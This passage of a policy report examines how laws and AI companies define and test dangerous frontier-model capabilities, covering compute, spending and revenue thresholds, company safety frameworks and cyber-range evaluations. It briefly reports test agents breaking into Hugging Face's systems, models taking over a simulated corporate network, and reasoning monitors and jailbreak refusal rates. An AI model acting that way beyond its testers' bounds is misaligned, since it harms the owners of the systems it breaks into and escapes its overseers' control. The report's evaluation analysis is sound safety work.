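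But a first filter still has to pass the right models to the next stage, and missing a model like R1 is a serious failure if R1's abilities are what worried the government. Compute is a reasonable way to get early notice of very large projects, but it offers little reassurance about smaller ones.

### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball, who has since worked at the White House and OpenAI, and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan would rather screen companies than models. They draft an example law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. Lawmakers could choose a different sum or count only spending on computation.

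They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after selling it, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if the bank makes a mistake elsewhere, so much financial regulation applies to the whole institution. AI developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a law that applies to each "new model" has to specify how much change makes a model new. A law that applies to the company can instead require regular reports on whatever it is building.

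A duty on the company can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or dozens of small models working together might do something that none of them could do alone.

Spending is also easier for legislators to understand than training methods, accountants can partly verify it, and a high threshold exempts start-ups. But it is hard to decide which spending counts. The sample law covers work on models meant to show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". The billion-dollar threshold is precise, but that phrase reintroduces much of the vagueness of "too advanced".

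A company might try to escape regulation by splitting itself into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few companies. They admit they have no very good solution for dangerous models behind the frontier. A billion-dollar trigger would miss a cheap model from a small company, even if that model could help somebody build a biological weapon. They suggest that society might then have to spend heavily on defences. California's legislators foresaw a similar problem and wrote into SB 53 that smaller or less advanced developers may one day need a law of their own.

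The state laws already combine the two approaches, but they use revenue instead of spending. Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer". If the developer's revenue, combined with that of the companies it controls or that control it, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has far more obligations.

A revenue threshold works well for established companies with large sales but badly for rich companies with none. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling anything. If a company like that trained a model above the compute threshold, it would have to report serious safety incidents to California and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not have to publish a safety framework or regularly send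 the state summaries of risks from internal use, as larger developers must. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it makes a model available to others, so a company that kept its model to itself would not have to publish anything.

It is odd that SB 53's revenue test can miss a secretive developer with billions of dollars and an unreleased model, since that is surely among the developers a regulator would most want to hear from. SB 53 describes its upper tier as meant for "well-resourced" developers, and a company with $3 billion in the bank is well resourced by any ordinary standard. Legislators could cover such companies by counting either revenue or spending.

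### Comparing a model with the best

A third way to screen models is by how close they are to the leaders. The Frontier Model Forum, as quoted by Brundage and colleagues, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Brundage and colleagues similarly define frontier AI as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. They also include whole systems, since the software around a model can add to what it does.

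Choosing models by their results on public tests has the advantage of measuring what they can do. An efficient model like R1 would have qualified at once. Outsiders can run the tests on any model they can use, so they don't have to rely on the developer's account of its training.

The drawback is that whether a model is covered depends on how fast other models improve. Suppose, with invented scores, that the best model scored 50 on a set of tests a year ago and the best now scores 80. Any model that scores more than 50 is less than a year behind, which might bring in twenty companies. If progress had been slower and the best model now scored only 52, the line would still be 50, but perhaps two companies would be above it. A model that scores 49 falls outside the definition in both cases, however dangerous it is. In the first case, the line rises to 80 the following year, and a model that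 scores 70 drops out.

The choice of tests also matters. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on unusual data might be dangerous in one field but do badly on general tests. They suggest several triggers, some aimed at particular risks, any one of which would be enough to prompt an examination. The Forum's phrase "widely deployed" leaves out models that developers hold back, even if they are the developers' best. Anthropic never gave Claude Mythos Preview a general release, so it would not raise the threshold for other developers' models even after a year.

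A developer also can't be sure before training where its model will rank, because it doesn't know what its rivals are about to release. Brundage and colleagues accept that cruder tests are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which is why they are more common in law. Their own definition is probably better suited to research and voluntary commitments, where developers aren't fined for misjudging a model's rank.

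### What the laws say now

The EU's AI Act uses both relative capability and compute. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model with such capabilities is classed as having "systemic risk", and its developer has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In practice, classification depends mostly on this threshold, because it is much easier to apply than a comparison with the most advanced models, which keep changing.

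The EU threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, though. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no such risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include test results, the number of users and the kinds of input a model can handle. Officials could therefore have designated R1 despite its small training budget, but someone would first have had to make the case for it.

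None of the three American state laws has a comparable way to cover an individual model below its threshold. Whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" under the June 2026 federal executive order depends on a classified cyber test, so outsiders cannot compare that category with the others. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 2.0 of a voluntary *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. The framework has no compute threshold and instead proposes grading risk by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it spreads.

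| Law or framework | Which models | Which companies | How the line can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those matching the most advanced; presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; Commission can add others | Any size | The Commission can amend the figure, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027; legislators decide |
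| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Yearly report from 2028 may recommend changes |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Yearly report from 2029 may recommend changes (Senate version of the bill) |
| China's TC260 framework 2.0, voluntary | No compute threshold; grades risk by use, intelligence and scale | No size test | The committee publishes a new version |

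The three states deliberately set matching thresholds. New York's legislators had first required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A cost test would have excluded some models as chips became cheaper, partly offsetting the tendency of a fixed compute threshold to cover more models over time. It would also have given developers a second figure to dispute.

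State laws differ more in the consequences of crossing their thresholds than in the thresholds themselves. Illinois is the only state that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), so a false alarm costs a company more there. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office that enforces the law. According to the New York State Legislature, that office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Outsiders will easily see which companies accept that they are covered, but not which ones should have filed and didn't.

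### Changing the number

Everyone who writes a compute threshold seems to agree that somebody will have to change it. They disagree about who should have the power.

EU law requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. This is much quicker than passing a new law, but the Commission must first decide that a change is necessary. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.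 The EU amended the AI Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus package, but the official text as of 27 July keeps the same threshold.

Raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would bring it into line with the American states and relieve many companies. It would also exempt the model in the worked example, at least until its developer added the reinforcement learning. People who want the AI Act to cover only the leaders would welcome that, but anyone worried about what a model at 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP can already do would want to see its test results first, because changing the threshold doesn't make the model safer.

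California considered a similar arrangement and dropped it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed that power and instead asked the Department of Technology for annual recommendations. Curl writes that the department can update the definition of a frontier model, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. This makes changes slower and gives companies more opportunity to lobby, but it also leaves the decision with people voters can remove.

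The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it stopped taking public comments in June 2026 (*Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). Under the law, it must aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. It must also consider international standards and follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treats deciding which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape the law for years.

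No single test meets all of the department's aims. Compute is the easiest to know in advance, but outsiders can verify it only if developers disclose it. Revenue is simple, and easy to verify if a company publishes audited accounts, but it reveals little about a model. Ranking a model against the best ones comes closest to the law's stated goal of covering models "at the frontier". Outsiders can check the ranking, but only once the model exists.

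A sensible revision would probably keep compute as the early warning, add a spending test for rich companies without revenue, and let officials bring in a smaller model when there is evidence that it is unusually capable. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting technically skilled regulators quickly exempt a harmless model. With both powers, officials could correct the mistakes that come with any fixed threshold. These powers would also bring back some of the discretion that critics disliked in the secret federal framework, so officials would need to publish their reasons, which would require them to describe the ability that worries them and show that the model has it.

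## Describing a dangerous capability precisely enough to test

A regulator who wants to regulate a small but unusually capable model first has to describe the ability that makes it worrying. Developers have been writing such descriptions since 2023 in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. California can fine the largest developers for breaking their own frameworks, so the wording has legal consequences. If the wording is vague, a company can decide what it means after seeing the test results.

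### From "dangerous at hacking" to a testable sentence

People who set a capability threshold usually start with a harm. They write a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could help to cause that harm, and look for the step that stops most people today. They then state what a model would have to do to get people past that step. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes Google DeepMind using roughly this method. DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. It calls this minimum a critical capability level.

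Suppose the harm is that criminals shut down a group of hospitals for several weeks. They have to break into one employee's computer, spread until they control the whole network, and then disable the backups and lock the files. If amateurs would manage these steps 50%, 2% and 50% of the time, their overall chance is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.5%. A model that made the break-in certain would only double that, to 1%, while one that raised the chance of taking over the network from 2% to 40% would multiply it by twenty, to 10%. These figures are invented, but if the real ones are similar, the threshold should be based on how much a model helps amateurs take over the network.

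"Dangerous at hacking" doesn't mention that step. "Can help people take over computer networks" does, but a decent textbook can also do that. "Can significantly help a novice take over a well-defended network" is about as precise as many published thresholds, yet two honest testers could still disagree about whether a model meets it. They might recruit different novices, attack different networks and have different ideas of what "significantly" means. A version they could both use might read:

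> Pairs of computer science graduates who have never broken into a system get the model, standard security-testing tools and ten working days. They take control of a fully patched and monitored copy of a hospital network at least five times as often as similar pairs who have the same tools and time but only AI models from 2023 or earlier.

Changing any part of that sentence could change the result. If the network's software is two years out of date, far more models may qualify. If the attackers are professionals, they may succeed so often without the model that it makes little difference. If the comparison pairs can use last month's best model, the new model may add almost nothing, even though both are dangerous.

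The sentence still needs a minimum success rate, such as one attempt in ten. Without it, if the comparison pairs never succeed, a single lucky success by the pairs using the model would meet the threshold. The sentence also covers only people using a model, so an AI agent that attacks by itself would need a separate threshold. And the more closely the sentence describes a hospital, the less it applies to power stations, so a company has to write either several narrow thresholds or a broad one that somebody must interpret. "Five times" and "ten working days" are still judgements about how much help is too much, but people can argue about them before the test.

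### How three companies word their thresholds

The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025). OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. Phrases in quotation marks are the companies' own.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind |
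|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon; separately, replace the scarce experts needed for a novel one | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats | Lets an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the laboratory work without human help | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" |
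| Cyberattack | No threshold | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or novel attacks planned and carried out from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or "double the rate of progress" | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of a Google AI research team |

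All three companies worry about an amateur with a biological weapon, but they ask testers for different evidence. OpenAI's High level covers creating a known threat, while Anthropic's threshold also includes deploying it. A model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen but could not help spread it might therefore be rated High at OpenAI and fall below Anthropic's threshold. DeepMind's wording requires testers to estimate how much harm would follow, which depends partly on how many people would try.

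The companies also choose different starting points for measuring uplift, the improvement a model makes to people's performance. OpenAI's High level compares novices who have the model with novices who have the tools of 2021, and DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023. These fixed starting points help testers notice when small improvements add up. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no stated starting point, so testers have to choose one when they judge whether a model can "significantly help".

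Anthropic uses footnotes to clarify its wording on novel weapons. A "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates, and the "small number" of specialists it would otherwise need to recruit from means hundreds, for example. The weapon must be able to cause consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Without such notes, testers have to interpret "significantly", "meaningful", "substantially" and "severe" for themselves, and could draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

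Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking ability. Its policy uses "catastrophic" only for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, a far higher threshold than California's 50 casualties. The Mythos decision shows that a company can act responsibly on a danger it hasn't defined, but outsiders then have no published threshold for judging its next decision.

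The same speed-up from automated research could count as extreme at one company and moderate at another. If AI doubled the pace of progress, it would probably meet Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI's Critical level requires something closer to a fivefold speed-up. It would meet DeepMind's threshold only if doubling the pace counts as "substantially" faster.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

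A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and suitable security during development. A Critical rating also requires safeguards against severe harm during development, even if the company does not plan to release the model. DeepMind links its levels to security against theft of the weights and, before an external launch, to a review of the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

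For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and defences against theft. For novel weapons, it would extend similar protections to more kinds of use and alert policymakers to the most worrying routes to an attack. Anthropic also recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, such as defences that can resist even well-resourced attackers, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

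### How good are the frameworks?

By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. All twelve described safeguards for released models and procedures for updating the policy. Eight described conditions under which they would halt development, and only seven said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Most thresholds were described in words, but xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied heavily on benchmark scores. Scores are easy to check but measure danger only indirectly, so a model can reach the threshold without being dangerous or be dangerous without reaching it.

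In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, graded the same twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. The researchers scored each company on every criterion and gave reasons for all 780 scores.

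Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of what was missing was feasible because other companies already did it. Most frameworks scored near zero on looking for risks nobody had listed yet. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

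The scores rate companies' written commitments, not how dangerous the companies are, whether they kept the commitments or whether the commitments would work, so a company with careful staff and a vague policy would score badly. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involved judgement, and the scores predate Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026. But they are fairly good evidence that an outsider who read the policies in 2025 could rarely predict what a company would do. That weakens laws like California's, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a vague commitment.

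### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. Because that level calls for safeguards during development, OpenAI acted before it was certain. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also began using software to check the model's written reasoning for signs of risky behaviour whenever the model worked as an agent.

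According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that Astra met the Critical definition. Unlike GPT-5.6, Astra built complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

OpenAI still had to interpret its own definition. The threshold requires exploits in "many" critical systems "without human intervention", but OpenAI explained the rating as meaning "without a person guiding each step". The second wording is looser, since a person might help occasionally without guiding every step. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could also have argued that a browser and an operating system weren't "many" systems, but OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

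OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite its Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The release was consistent with OpenAI's framework, in which "Critical" describes what a model could do without safeguards. OpenAI may release such a model if it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

Those safeguards included training the model to refuse more harmful requests, classifiers to catch abuse, and monitors that could stop unauthorised actions. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6. A small group of testers got access to its advanced hacking abilities first, with wider access for defenders to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the precautions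 might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Before release, OpenAI required that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its framework sets no minimum refusal rate or maximum chance of a successful attack. The 91.5% figure covers only the model's own refusals, and other safeguards may catch many of the remaining requests, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards as a whole were sufficient. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had done a good deal of work, but not how close it had come to deciding against release.

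It is also hard to tell how much delay the rating caused. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but the pause covered part of its training. The company held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. OpenAI might have strengthened its security after the break-in even without a Critical level in its framework.

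OpenAI has since given GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. Critical is the highest level in its framework, so a model that barely qualifies gets the same rating as one that far exceeds the definition. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this problem. For each major risk, companies that sign it agree to define at least one level that their model has not yet reached. If a model reaches the top level, the company has to define a higher one.

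### Anthropic and the word "expect"

A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. For the second, the company must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

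"Double the rate" means two years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold improvement. Because improvements compound, doubling the rate would make the year's improvement 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, since twice as much research can produce less than twice as much progress.

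In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. It was less confident in the private version. Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could still plausibly be above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

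METR published its conclusions on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

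Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a broader investigation, in which METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They estimated that in the autumn Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

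The condition about the cause is therefore fairly easy to meet, because automation need only plausibly have played a large role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also noted that METR had found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. The factor of two is harder to judge because it falls inside nearly every range METR gave. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, read its report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Someone who preferred METR's alternative estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, could reasonably disagree.

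On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this decision on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models", not on its observations of existing ones. A day earlier, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety report is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is going.

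Without the words "or expect", Anthropic would have had to decide whether an uncertain measurement was above two. The words are worth including because a benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have built the better models, so a company that waits for clear evidence may apply its safeguards too late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, especially when the company does not say which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

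Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. At this level, it plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, and says its own testers should become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its reward programme. If a risk report on such a model leaves out information that readers need to assess the danger, at least one outside reviewer must see a much fuller version. Anthropic's promise to delay development for as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk applies only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. On 10 November, it said it was still evaluating the implications of its decision.

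### Do companies move the line as they approach it?

Critics complain that companies rewrite their thresholds and safeguards just as these begin to matter. Anthropic's policy has changed the most visibly, partly because the company publishes a dated log of the changes and its reasons for them.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate and adapt without human help no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | The level it had chosen did not justify them |
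| October 2024 | Testers no longer have to use tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict |
| May 2025 | A security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The threats at that level did not warrant it |
| February 2026 | Stricter safeguards for future models become recommendations to the industry | A company that pauses alone may leave the lead to less careful rivals |
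| July 2026 | AI progress must actually be speeding up, not merely be faster than it would be without AI | A steady trend may simply continue |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic first applied that security standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The July 2026 change took effect a week before the date by which METR later thought the company might have crossed the research threshold. People usually discover faults in a rule when they try to use it, so this timing doesn't prove bad faith. But someone trying to avoid a commitment would probably change it then too.

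OpenAI has also changed what its levels require. Under the first version of its framework, from December 2023, it could release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. In April 2025 it replaced those limits with a requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, the standard it later applied to Astra. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SaferAI's researchers warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

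The companies say the early wording was poor, and for some of these changes that explanation is convincing. Nobody in 2023 had much experience of describing dangerous AI abilities, and a threshold that harmless models meet wastes effort that could go into testing dangerous ones. Anthropic found that running comprehensive tests every three months led its staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. After revising its research threshold in both April and July 2026, it also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision ruled out one of the easier ways to meet the threshold, but Anthropic still declared it met four months later, which counts against the idea that the revision was designed to avoid that outcome.

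In February 2026, Anthropic changed what it would do at a threshold, and poor wording wasn't the reason. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's argument about less careful rivals may be right, but it already had competitors when it made the commitment in 2023. If a company can withdraw a promise because keeping it would let competitors get ahead, the promise offers little protection when people most need it.

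SaferAI's researchers suggest publishing every change with a justification, so that outsiders can tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or weakening its commitments. Anthropic's log does this reasonably well. Such logs would be more useful if companies also stated, with each revision, whether any model they had already built or were training would have crossed the old threshold.

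## Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

A company may not know whether a model has crossed a threshold, even if the threshold is well worded and never changes. Some tests take only hours but measure something fairly remote from the harm. Tests that come closer to measuring the harm can take so long that the developer has replaced the model before the results arrive.

### Question sets

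The cheapest test is a benchmark of questions with known answers. Writing good questions can cost $100,000 or more, but after that, testers can test each new model on them for very little money.

A model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses probably won't be much help to somebody trying to grow one, so testers can easily clear a model that scores badly. A good score is harder to interpret. It means the model has the knowledge, but a novice would still have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the laboratory work. The model may also have seen the questions during training.

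Testers can learn more by giving the questions to people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But on one long virology test, novices scored about the same with AI (0.534) as without it (0.582). Everyone taking that test had been given the key scientific paper, so the researchers suspect that the models' usual advantage was in finding the right literature.

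### Agent tasks

Testers can also give a model tools and a job to do. In cybersecurity, the usual job is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. The security company Irregular uses a harder set built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34.

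Success on these challenges shows that the model can use a skill, not just describe it. But most challenges test one skill at a time, and a real attack may need dozens of steps in a row. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it will complete the whole attack only 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it will complete the attack 72% of the time. A small improvement on separate tasks can therefore turn a model that usually fails at real attacks into one that usually succeeds.

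### Simulated networks

To test whole attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. With so few attempts, its true success rate could have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

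That network was small and weakly defended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from a much harder one. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The builders of earlier ranges planted a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy's builders did not.

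The most detailed press account, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), describes a company network with separate parts for ordinary business, system management and research. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. Each model started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. It had to recover the hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator account in the research part, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. The testers told it only the objective.

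| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of the 11 that finished | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models worked out how the hardened services behaved by forming and testing hypotheses, and they built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

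Several test conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. Nobody was watching the network, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates released from September 2026 onwards, although GPT-6.2 Astra was tested in mid-November.

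AISI also misconfigured the network's router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They reached protected services without first breaking into the network's outward-facing machines, so the test is weak evidence about whether they could have done so. AISI could find out by fixing the router and rerunning the test.

Other conditions made the models look weaker than they might be. The institute notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. Zero Energy was also unusual in having no real users to trick and no forgotten old machines to exploit. It had no cloud services, which most companies rely on, so it is hard to say whether a typical company would be easier or harder to attack.

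The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. They show that the models can take over a carefully built but undefended network, not that they can do it while a security team is looking for intruders. A company with good monitoring might notice a 15-hour attack, but at $168 an attempt, a criminal could afford to attack hundreds of companies and wait for one that doesn't notice. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to these tests, which seems the most useful next step.

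### Time horizons

A time horizon summarises a model's performance on many tasks in a single number. METR proposed the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a large collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then ran AI models on the same tasks. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The researchers fitted a curve to this pattern to find the task length, measured in human time, at which a model would succeed half the time. If that length is 12 hours, the model has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, however quickly the model itself works.

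Time horizons allow models released years apart to be compared on one scale, which few benchmarks do. But a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails at about half of the tasks that take people 12 hours. That is far too unreliable for many jobs, though perhaps good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The horizon also depends on which tasks are used, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's are unrealistic. A long horizon on software tasks is relevant to a threshold for automated AI research, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could help somebody grow a virus.

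New tasks are expensive because someone has to time experts doing them. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), estimates that timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign people to use either an AI model or only the tools they already had, then compare how well the two groups do the real task.

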